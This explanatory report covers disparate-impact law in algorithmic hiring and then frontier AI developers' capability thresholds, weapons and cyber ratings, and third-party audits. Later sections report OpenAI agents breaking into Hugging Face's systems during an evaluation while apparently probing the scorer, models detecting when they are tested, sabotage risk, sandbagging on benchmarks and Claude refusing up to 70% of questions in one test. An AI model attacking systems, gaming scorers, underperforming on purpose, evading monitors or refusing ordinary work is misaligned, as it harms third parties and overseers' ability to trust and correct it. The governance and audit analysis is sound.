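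The objection about the burden of proof is stronger. Under the 1991 Act, the employer must persuade the court that its practice is justified. If a court presumes that aptitude tests are job-related, that burden shifts to the rejected applicant. The Office's list of presumptively acceptable requirements also includes the two that the Supreme Court struck down in Griggs, a high-school diploma and an aptitude test. The Office tries to reconcile its list with Griggs by arguing that Duke Power's history of segregation made intentional discrimination a serious risk, but the Court decided the case on the basis that the company had no such intent.

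The former officials make a weaker argument when they say that the Court has applied both halves of Title VII without constitutional difficulty. The Ricci majority reconciled the ban on intentional discrimination with the disparate-impact provisions, but said it was not deciding the constitutional question. In Inclusive Communities, the Court warned that liability based on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional doubts. The Court could therefore accept some of the Office's argument, though it has not done so yet. The former officials add that Callais concerned drawing electoral districts, a very different setting from hiring.

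Critics also object that the Office offers no evidence that employers respond to the doctrine by making race-based choices. Ricci is one case, and New Haven lost it, which gave every other employer a reason not to copy the city. The Office replies that New Haven felt pressure from the doctrine even though it would not have been liable. That is a fair reading of one city's conduct, but it does not show how often employers make race-based choices when they could validate the test or choose a better one.

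Legal scholars had disagreed about this long before 2026. The Office draws on Gail Heriot, who argued in 2020 that the doctrine makes nearly every hiring practice presumptively illegal. Richard Primus, whose earlier work the Office also cites, argued in 2010 for a narrower reading of Ricci, in which the wrong was taking a result away from identifiable people who had already sat the exam. Redesigning a test beforehand has no such victims, and the Ricci majority allowed employers to consider at that stage how to make a test fair to everyone.

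This disagreement matters for software. The Office treats even a race-neutral step as intentional discrimination if the employer took it to change the racial balance. A vendor that trains fifty equally accurate models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap comes close to doing that. Yet under the Office's third correction, an employer that refuses an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative risks liability. The Office does not explain how an employer could adopt the alternative because it is less discriminatory without committing intentional discrimination as the Office defines it. Primus's reading avoids the problem, because the vendor chooses the model before anyone applies.

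The former officials' last objection was that disparate impact gives employers one of their few legal reasons to check whether an automated system creates unjustified barriers. An employer that relies on the opinion could buy an untested screener and presume it valid.

### Title VII and private lawsuits

The opinion does not bind courts, and Title VII still allows workers and applicants to sue over disparate impact. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they can sue even if it declines to act. If the Guidelines were rescinded, employers would still have to justify practices that have a disparate impact. They would no longer have official instructions for doing so, though courts might still treat the old ones as persuasive, according to National Law Review (2026).

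A separate EEOC proposal, not yet open for comment, may have a larger practical effect because it would remove the Guidelines' requirement that employers keep records showing how their selection procedures affect each race, ethnic group and sex. Without those records, an auditor cannot calculate an impact ratio, and a rejected applicant has little chance of proving one. Employers would still have a general duty to preserve hiring records, but that helps little if they never recorded applicants' race or sex.

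*Mobley v. Workday* is the most important private lawsuit over hiring software so far. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, and that the software had screened him out. Workday answered that it was not his prospective employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Before its leadership changed, the EEOC had filed a brief supporting the position that the vendor could be sued.

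In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action open to people aged forty and over who had applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020. That step requires only that their complaints be similar enough to handle together, and Workday can ask the judge to reverse it once both sides have exchanged evidence. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the age-discrimination statute protects employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held the opposite, so the law on this point depends on where the applicant sues.

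None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone. The collective claim also concerns age, which the Office of Legal Counsel did not address and the Uniform Guidelines never covered. The case could therefore produce the first major judgment on a hiring algorithm without testing the Office's opinion or the four-fifths rule. Employers also have an easier defence under the age statute, since they can rely on any reasonable factor other than age.

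### State law moves in both directions

Fourteen state attorneys general have said in joint guidance that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable. New Jersey has written the doctrine into rules that cover automated hiring tools. Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from June 2027 its Human Rights Act will state the disparate-impact rule for employment more broadly.

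Massachusetts has used older laws. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that she alleged had failed to test its automated underwriting for disparate impact. One of the model's inputs was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest agreed to set up fair-lending tests, internal controls and risk assessments for its models and to report to her office. The input resembles the education data that prompted the Upstart monitorship, but this time a public official demanded the testing. Because the case settled, no court decided how large a disparity would have been unlawful.

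Colorado adopted a nondiscrimination criterion for AI and soon withdrew it. A 2024 act required companies that develop or use high-risk AI, such as systems that help decide on jobs, loans or housing, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act's definition of discrimination included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. The legislature first postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The order singled out Colorado's act, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

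In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side. The department argued, much as the Office of Legal Counsel would in June, that the act pushed companies towards discrimination. It objected that the act required them to guard against disparate impact but exempted efforts to increase diversity. In May, before any judge had ruled on that argument, the legislature replaced the act with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to give notices, explain adverse decisions, and let people correct data and ask for human review. It drops the general duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, though the state's ordinary civil-rights laws still apply.

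### What an affected person can still do

Anyone can read Title VII, the Guidelines and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, but enforcement policy is harder to see. The instruction to close disparate-impact charges was an internal memo that became public through the press, and the EEOC took its criminal-records guidance off its website after the vote.

A rejected applicant can still dispute how an employer applied the rule, but now without help from the agency's investigators. Someone turned down for an hourly job is unlikely to pay for a statistician and a lawyer unless many others join the case. Applicants in New Jersey or Illinois can also go to a state agency. People who receive services from a federally funded body cannot bring a private disparate-impact claim under Title VI.

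People who want to change the rule itself can lobby Congress or a state legislature, bring a test case, or comment when an agency asks for comments. In 1991 supporters of disparate impact regained through Congress ground they had lost in court. Its opponents have since used elections, lawsuits and appointments to weaken it. Colorado's original duty of care was on the statute book for two years but never took effect.

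## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Frontier developers write their own criteria for dangerous AI abilities, whereas civil-rights criteria come from outside the company under audit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a 2024 summit in South Korea at which 16 companies promised to set thresholds for risks they would regard as intolerable unless they could reduce them. The companies could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimated risk, or by other factors. Those that have published thresholds have mostly used capabilities.

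### The parts of a framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the usual parts: risk domains, capability thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and a condition for holding a model back. Its risk domains, the kinds of harm the company watches for, are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation of people; and a combined domain for models that speed up AI research or undermine human control.

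Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It works out how a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. For weapons, a model reaches the threshold if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

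Evaluations test how close a model is to a threshold. Google's testers try to give the model the tools and extra computing power that a real user might add. Because a model can improve between assessments, Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. If a model reaches the alert threshold, staff examine it more closely. They may decide that the model is still far from the critical level and move the alert threshold.

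Safeguards come in two kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model, for example by training it to refuse requests or by closing the accounts of people who misuse it.

If a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google releases it only after an internal governance body judges the remaining risk acceptable. That judgement can depend on what competitors have released. If another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release would add little risk. A model that Google had judged too risky to release could therefore become acceptable after a competitor's release, with no change to the model or its safeguards.

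Anthropic makes its condition depend on competitors more openly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt from those it recommends to the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model that can largely automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched them.

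Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, although Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for the change. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases. To check whether Anthropic broke either promise, an auditor would need to know how far ahead the company was and what it knew about other companies' unreleased models.

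### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

A capability threshold describes an ability without specifying how much harm would follow from it. Koessler and colleagues contrast it with a risk threshold, which limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable if below 1 in a million.

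They recommend using a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold. A company would first decide how much additional risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model, a map of the steps from a model's abilities to the harm, and find the ability at which the risk becomes too high. Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.1 percentage points a year in the chance of an attack with a home-made pathogen, and 20 groups a year attempt one. The model may raise each group's chance of success by at most

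0.001 / 20 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. The capability threshold is the level of help that produces that increase. If 200 groups make the attempt, the limit falls to one in 200,000.

Nobody knows the number of groups that precisely, and a trial would need many thousands of teams to detect such a small change. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They also warn that a risk threshold would give a company a reason to produce low risk estimates. But a company that doesn't base its capability thresholds on a risk threshold could set them at any level, and in 2024 Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether the companies' thresholds kept risk acceptable.

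A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. Companies can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that better data and algorithms can increase a model's abilities without more compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, an ability that required 3 × 10²⁵ operations one year would require 10²⁵ the next and about 3 × 10²⁴ the year after, well below the EU threshold. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny.

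### What the thresholds say and which have numbers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meta based its first framework, published in February 2025, on catastrophic scenarios and how much a model would help someone carry them out. xAI's August 2025 framework set limits on how models behave in tests.

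| Company | Version | Part of one threshold | Numbers in the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for novel weapons | Yes, mainly for AI research |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Exploits unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", in the company's 2026 summary | Yes, for AI self-improvement |
| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | Results in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | None |
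| Meta | First version, February 2025 | Would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | None |
| xAI | August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Yes, for test results |

Three of the companies have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's includes a doubling of the rate of progress. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to sustain, for several months, a pace at which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google's threshold refers to "substantial" acceleration and gives no figure. A lasting threefold acceleration would therefore meet Anthropic's figure but not OpenAI's, and Google's staff would have to decide whether it was substantial.

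Anthropic and Google also have thresholds for replacing human researchers. Anthropic's requires a model that can do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google's requires one that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at "approximately comparable" cost. An auditor who found that the AI cost three times as much as the human researchers would know that it met Anthropic's cost condition, but not whether it met Google's.

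Whether a model meets Meta's threshold depends on what other tools are available, because a model does not "uniquely" enable an attack that another tool would make equally possible.

xAI's figure is easy to check but measures safeguards, not ability. It also illustrates how an exact criterion can be inadequate. Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted queries, which is within the limit, and each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success. A persistent user who tries 50 times has a 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%, chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer may not be enough to do harm, but the pass mark alone does not show how much protection the public gets.

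### Claude Opus 5.5 and the weapons thresholds

In 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the first of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the second.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known kind of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model must be able to fill the specialist's role from the weapon's design to its release.

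A model can reach CB-1 without reaching CB-2, because explaining known methods to a beginner takes less skill than replacing a leading expert. Evaluators assess CB-1 by measuring how much better a beginner does with the model's help, and CB-2 by determining whether an expert team using the model still needs to hire a leading expert.

The thresholds do not come with tests, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Testers cannot run the most direct experiment, which would be letting a team build a weapon, so they use substitutes such as exam questions, planning exercises or laboratory work with harmless materials, and then judge what the results imply.

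Suppose specialists find that a model matches them at designing an agent and preparing it for release but makes mistakes when checking whether the design works. Two experts may accept these results but disagree about what the team could do with the model. One may conclude that the team would still need to recruit a specialist, so the model is below CB-2. The other may think that recent PhDs would catch the mistakes themselves, so the model has reached CB-2.

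Under the policy, Anthropic's internal experts assess the risks and colleagues criticise the draft of its periodic risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. A CB-1 verdict commits Anthropic to maintain safeguards such as software that blocks dangerous requests, checks on trusted users and rewards for people who report ways around the blocks. If a model reached CB-2, Anthropic would extend protections at least that strong to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It recommends much stronger safeguards for the industry, which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. Anthropic expects this to require roughly level 4 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. Moving from CB-1 to CB-2 therefore changes Anthropic's recommendations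 to the industry more than its own commitments.

Anthropic revised the wording of its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic described the change as a clarification. However, a model that saves such a team a year of work without replacing its leading specialist might reach the old threshold but not the new one.

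### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. This meant that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

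Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a model fails unless there is evidence that it is safe. A finding that the model meets the threshold requires evidence that it has the ability. A developer that uses the first standard will apply stronger safeguards earlier, sometimes to a harmless model. An auditor needs to know which standard the company intended, because Astra failed the first standard 25 days before it failed the second.

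Anthropic faced similar doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Unlike OpenAI, which reported that it was uncertain, Anthropic determined that the model did not cross the threshold then in force, which concerned AI research. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still took some of the precautions that crossing the threshold would have led to. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had earlier promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

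One of Google's thresholds specifies the burden of proof. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness if its abilities to evade basic oversight and to use details of its own circumstances mean that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. This wording doesn't define the abilities any more precisely, but an auditor can tell that the level counts as reached when the evidence is inconclusive.

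In November 2026 OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the company's evidence. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of the 948, 588 were previously unknown. These figures leave little doubt that the model is powerful, but "helped develop" does not establish that it worked without a person guiding each step. A strict auditor might also ask whether two pieces of software, however important, count as "many" systems.

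### Would two competent auditors agree?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has more numbers than its weapons thresholds, so it should be easier to apply. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or if Anthropic finds a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automation.

Two auditors would probably have agreed about the first route in late 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

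The second route requires the rate of progress to double. Because gains in AI multiply, this means fitting two years of gains into one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally uses 3 times as much compute each year and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years in one would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If compute still grows by only 3 times, algorithms must supply the remaining 81/3 = 27 times. Since 27 = 3³, automation would have to fit three years of algorithmic progress into one, so doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough.

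Readers of the policy's third version, published in February 2026, noticed that the threshold could mean a doubling of either overall progress or productivity. Anthropic removed that ambiguity in April and revised the threshold again in July. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

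The July revision matters if other sources of progress are slowing. Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year and would now be threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate relative to what it would have been, since 9 = 3², but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold crossed in this case, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

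In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. An auditor who compared this finding with a world without AI help might call the threshold almost met. One who compared it with the fastest past progress would need different data, and both would have to decide whether "nearly" was enough. In the same month Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Swedish news site's AI-written summary of a Financial Times report. That may mean the company now treats the research threshold as crossed.

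Auditors will probably find it easier to agree about procedures and compute. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anyone with the company's logs could check this, given a definition of "new frontier model". That check would not establish whether 14 days is long enough, and Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90.

Auditors are least likely to agree on phrases such as "significantly help" and "severe scale". Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. An independent newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. For these thresholds, an auditor can check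 that the company ran the tests it described and that the right people signed the decision, but another auditor could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from the same results.

### Why developers avoid numbers

Anthropic dropped its prespecified evaluations in October 2024, mainly because tests chosen in advance may be wrong for later models. It said they could miss emerging risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. For the same reason, it now avoids fixed lists of future safeguards and asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

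Fixed tests can go out of date. If a company classed a model as dangerous once it scored 80% on a set of biology questions, that threshold would become meaningless when every model, including harmless ones, scored 95%. The company could also train its models to do badly on those questions.

Critics object that a company cannot fail a vague criterion, and Anthropic's record gives the objection some support. In 2024, Anthropic first reviewed how well it had followed its policy. It found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It could measure the delay because the policy set a three-month interval. It then extended the interval to six months and replaced some specific testing rules with more general requirements, which reduced the ways it could be seen to fall short.

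The Astra case is evidence against the strongest version of the objection. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber abilities has no figure, yet the company decided that a model had reached it and accepted that it needed stronger safeguards. Commentators had complained about the wording of the lower threshold, High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, called it "pretty vague" and pointed out that a model might greatly increase human attackers' abilities without "automating" an attack.

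The objection applies more strongly to the safeguards. According to the same post, it was very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse had to provide. Google requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", as judged by its own governance body. A company can admit that a model is dangerous and then find its safeguards sufficient. Outsiders can show that it broke its rule only if it skipped a step or misreported the evidence.

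OpenAI has since proposed a more measurable approach. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company wants leading developers to agree on shared capability thresholds and to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, and a lower figure means better prediction. For a sequence of N words, the formula is

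perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.

Two auditors who measured the same model's perplexity on the same text would get the same figure, though they would have to agree on how to divide the text into units and make sure that the model had not seen it in training. But perplexity measures general ability, not whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a network. OpenAI acknowledges that such measures do not guarantee control, and wants developers to show at the first threshold that they can monitor their models' behaviour well enough. The companies would then have to agree on what counts as adequate monitoring.

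## Audits of a developer against its own safety framework

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025, but outsiders and many of the companies' own staff had no reliable way to tell whether the companies followed them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposed compliance reviews by independent outsiders, which banks, airlines and nuclear operators already use. By then Anthropic and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission such reviews.

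### What a compliance reviewer checks

A reviewer begins by listing the commitments in the framework. The easiest method is to grade each one as written, for example as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. Readers can then match the results to the published text. But a promise to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report is hard to grade, because one reviewer might accept a single email to an outside expert while another might want written comments from several.

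A company that wants a more exact result can break each commitment into controls, specific measures that either exist or don't. In one of the paper's examples, a company has five controls to keep its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after the model's release. They include two named staff who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls. If one of the five is missing and the reviewer tests three, there is a 40% chance of finding nothing wrong, because four of the ten possible selections leave out the missing control.

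Controls make an audit's conclusion more precise, but the company writes them or hires a firm to write them. The reviewer therefore relies on both the company's published framework and the company's own interpretation of what it requires, much as an accountant does when a client supplies a "basis of preparation" for a vague law. A company could meet every control on a list that interprets its promises leniently.

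Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of the review, from the cheapest to the most thorough.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily communications, system logs and tests of models |
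| Criterion | The framework as written | A short set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | Nothing has to stop | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

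Under the minimalist version, a company could fail the review, release its model the next day and announce only that a review had happened. Even under the comprehensive version, the company decides beforehand which areas are key and which actions would have to wait, and it is free to act on only the findings it agrees with. The researchers considered a stricter rule, under which those actions would wait until the company complied in every area, but left it out of all three versions because it would reduce flexibility too much.

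### Benefits and costs of a review

The main expected benefit is that companies will keep more of their promises. The evidence comes from other fields, where researchers have found that employees perform better when they expect an audit and sometimes tell outsiders about problems they have kept from senior managers. A review also gives the board information that doesn't come from the managers it supervises. Competitors may benefit too, since some developers judge acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have released.

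Reviews take money and staff time, and they expose secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside contractors at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may withhold information for fear of retaliation or of breaking a confidentiality agreement. As with bias audits, a reviewer who wants to be hired again may be lenient with the client. No one kind of firm has all the right skills. The Big Four know how to run compliance reviews and protect confidential files but have little experience of frontier models. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have the technical knowledge but, as of 2025, had never carried out a compliance review.

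Vague commitments are harder to fix with money. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company "may also" consult outside experts, so a reviewer can't fail it for not consulting them. The paper recommends stating when consultation is required. That would make the review more informative, but it would also give the company more ways to fail, as Anthropic's fixed testing interval did.

### Claims, standards and levels of assurance

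*Frontier AI Auditing* describes a broader job for the auditor, who would verify particular claims, such as how much compute the company used to train a model, and evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Those standards would come from the company's safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Where these give too little guidance, experts would write criteria for new risks. Companies, auditors, regulators and standards bodies would develop the criteria together.

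At present, most audit criteria come from the company's own policies. The paper acknowledges that regulations contain few substantive standards and mostly require a company to have a safety policy of some kind. It also compares the risks it wants audits to cover with those in the policies of seven large developers. The policies fully cover only information security, and partly cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. An auditor who used only these policies would therefore have no standard for judging some of the evidence.

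The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. A confirmatory assessment checks a conclusion the developer has already reached, for example by repeating its tests. A robustness assessment looks for weaknesses in the developer's methods or safeguards, such as a biology test that is too easy to reveal what a model can do. Neither kind of assessor is normally asked whether the developer put the threshold in the right place.

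*Frontier AI Auditing* also grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
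| AAL-2 | Months | Internal safety documents, decision records, staff in several departments | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

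If a developer claims that it tests every model before using it, an AAL-1 auditor can read the test reports and ask staff to confirm that the reports are complete. At AAL-2 the auditor can repeat some of the tests and inspect the records of who approved the release. Only an auditor at AAL-3 or above would expect to discover a large model that the company had never mentioned. Undisclosed models matter because a company may control its flagship product well while its staff use an experimental model with fewer restrictions. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

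These levels describe how far a reader can trust the auditor's conclusion, not how demanding the criterion is. An AAL-4 audit could therefore show almost beyond doubt that a company had kept a weak commitment.

### What outside reviewers have found

Most outside reviews so far have tested a company's conclusion about one model or one incident, not its compliance with a whole framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. In that 2025 report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that its models would act against their developers in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR used that conclusion as its criterion and agreed with it, but questioned parts of the argument.

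In 2026 METR reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again accepted the overall conclusion but disputed some of the supporting claims. One concern was that the model could often detect when it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR drew some of its confidence from the weeks in which people had already used the model without a serious incident, evidence that is not available when deciding whether to release a model.

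The agreement between METR and Anthropic is also less precise than it sounds. Two experts could both call a risk "very low" when one means a chance of one in a thousand and the other means one in a million. Anthropic's policy sets no numerical limit on sabotage risk that would make METR and Anthropic check whether they mean the same thing.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 tested a company's use of its own threshold more directly. Anyone can download these models' weights and remove their safeguards, so OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It judged that even this version fell short of OpenAI's "High" capability threshold. Outside experts, including METR, reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and rejected others. The reviewers could object to how OpenAI looked for dangerous abilities, but OpenAI defined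 "High" and made the final decision.

In the same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with their internal evaluations. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. The companies had not agreed on a pass mark, and a high refusal rate can count as caution or as unhelpfulness. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers fixed some of the problems the institutes found.

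METR's investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack had no pass mark either. It set out to establish what happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, which it could do without deciding whether OpenAI had broken a rule. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the agents as trying to cheat on the test. METR was more specific, reporting that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

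METR's November finding on how much AI help speeds up Anthropic's progress, discussed earlier, comes closest to a test of a written threshold.

### What the embedded evaluators will measure against

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo added that some of the worst risks come from models that companies use internally before release, and from the controls around them. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

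Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks of building its models, but this does not set a level of risk at which they would have to report a failure.

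Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its programme, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has the most definite criteria. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that OpenAI wants Apollo to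 assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

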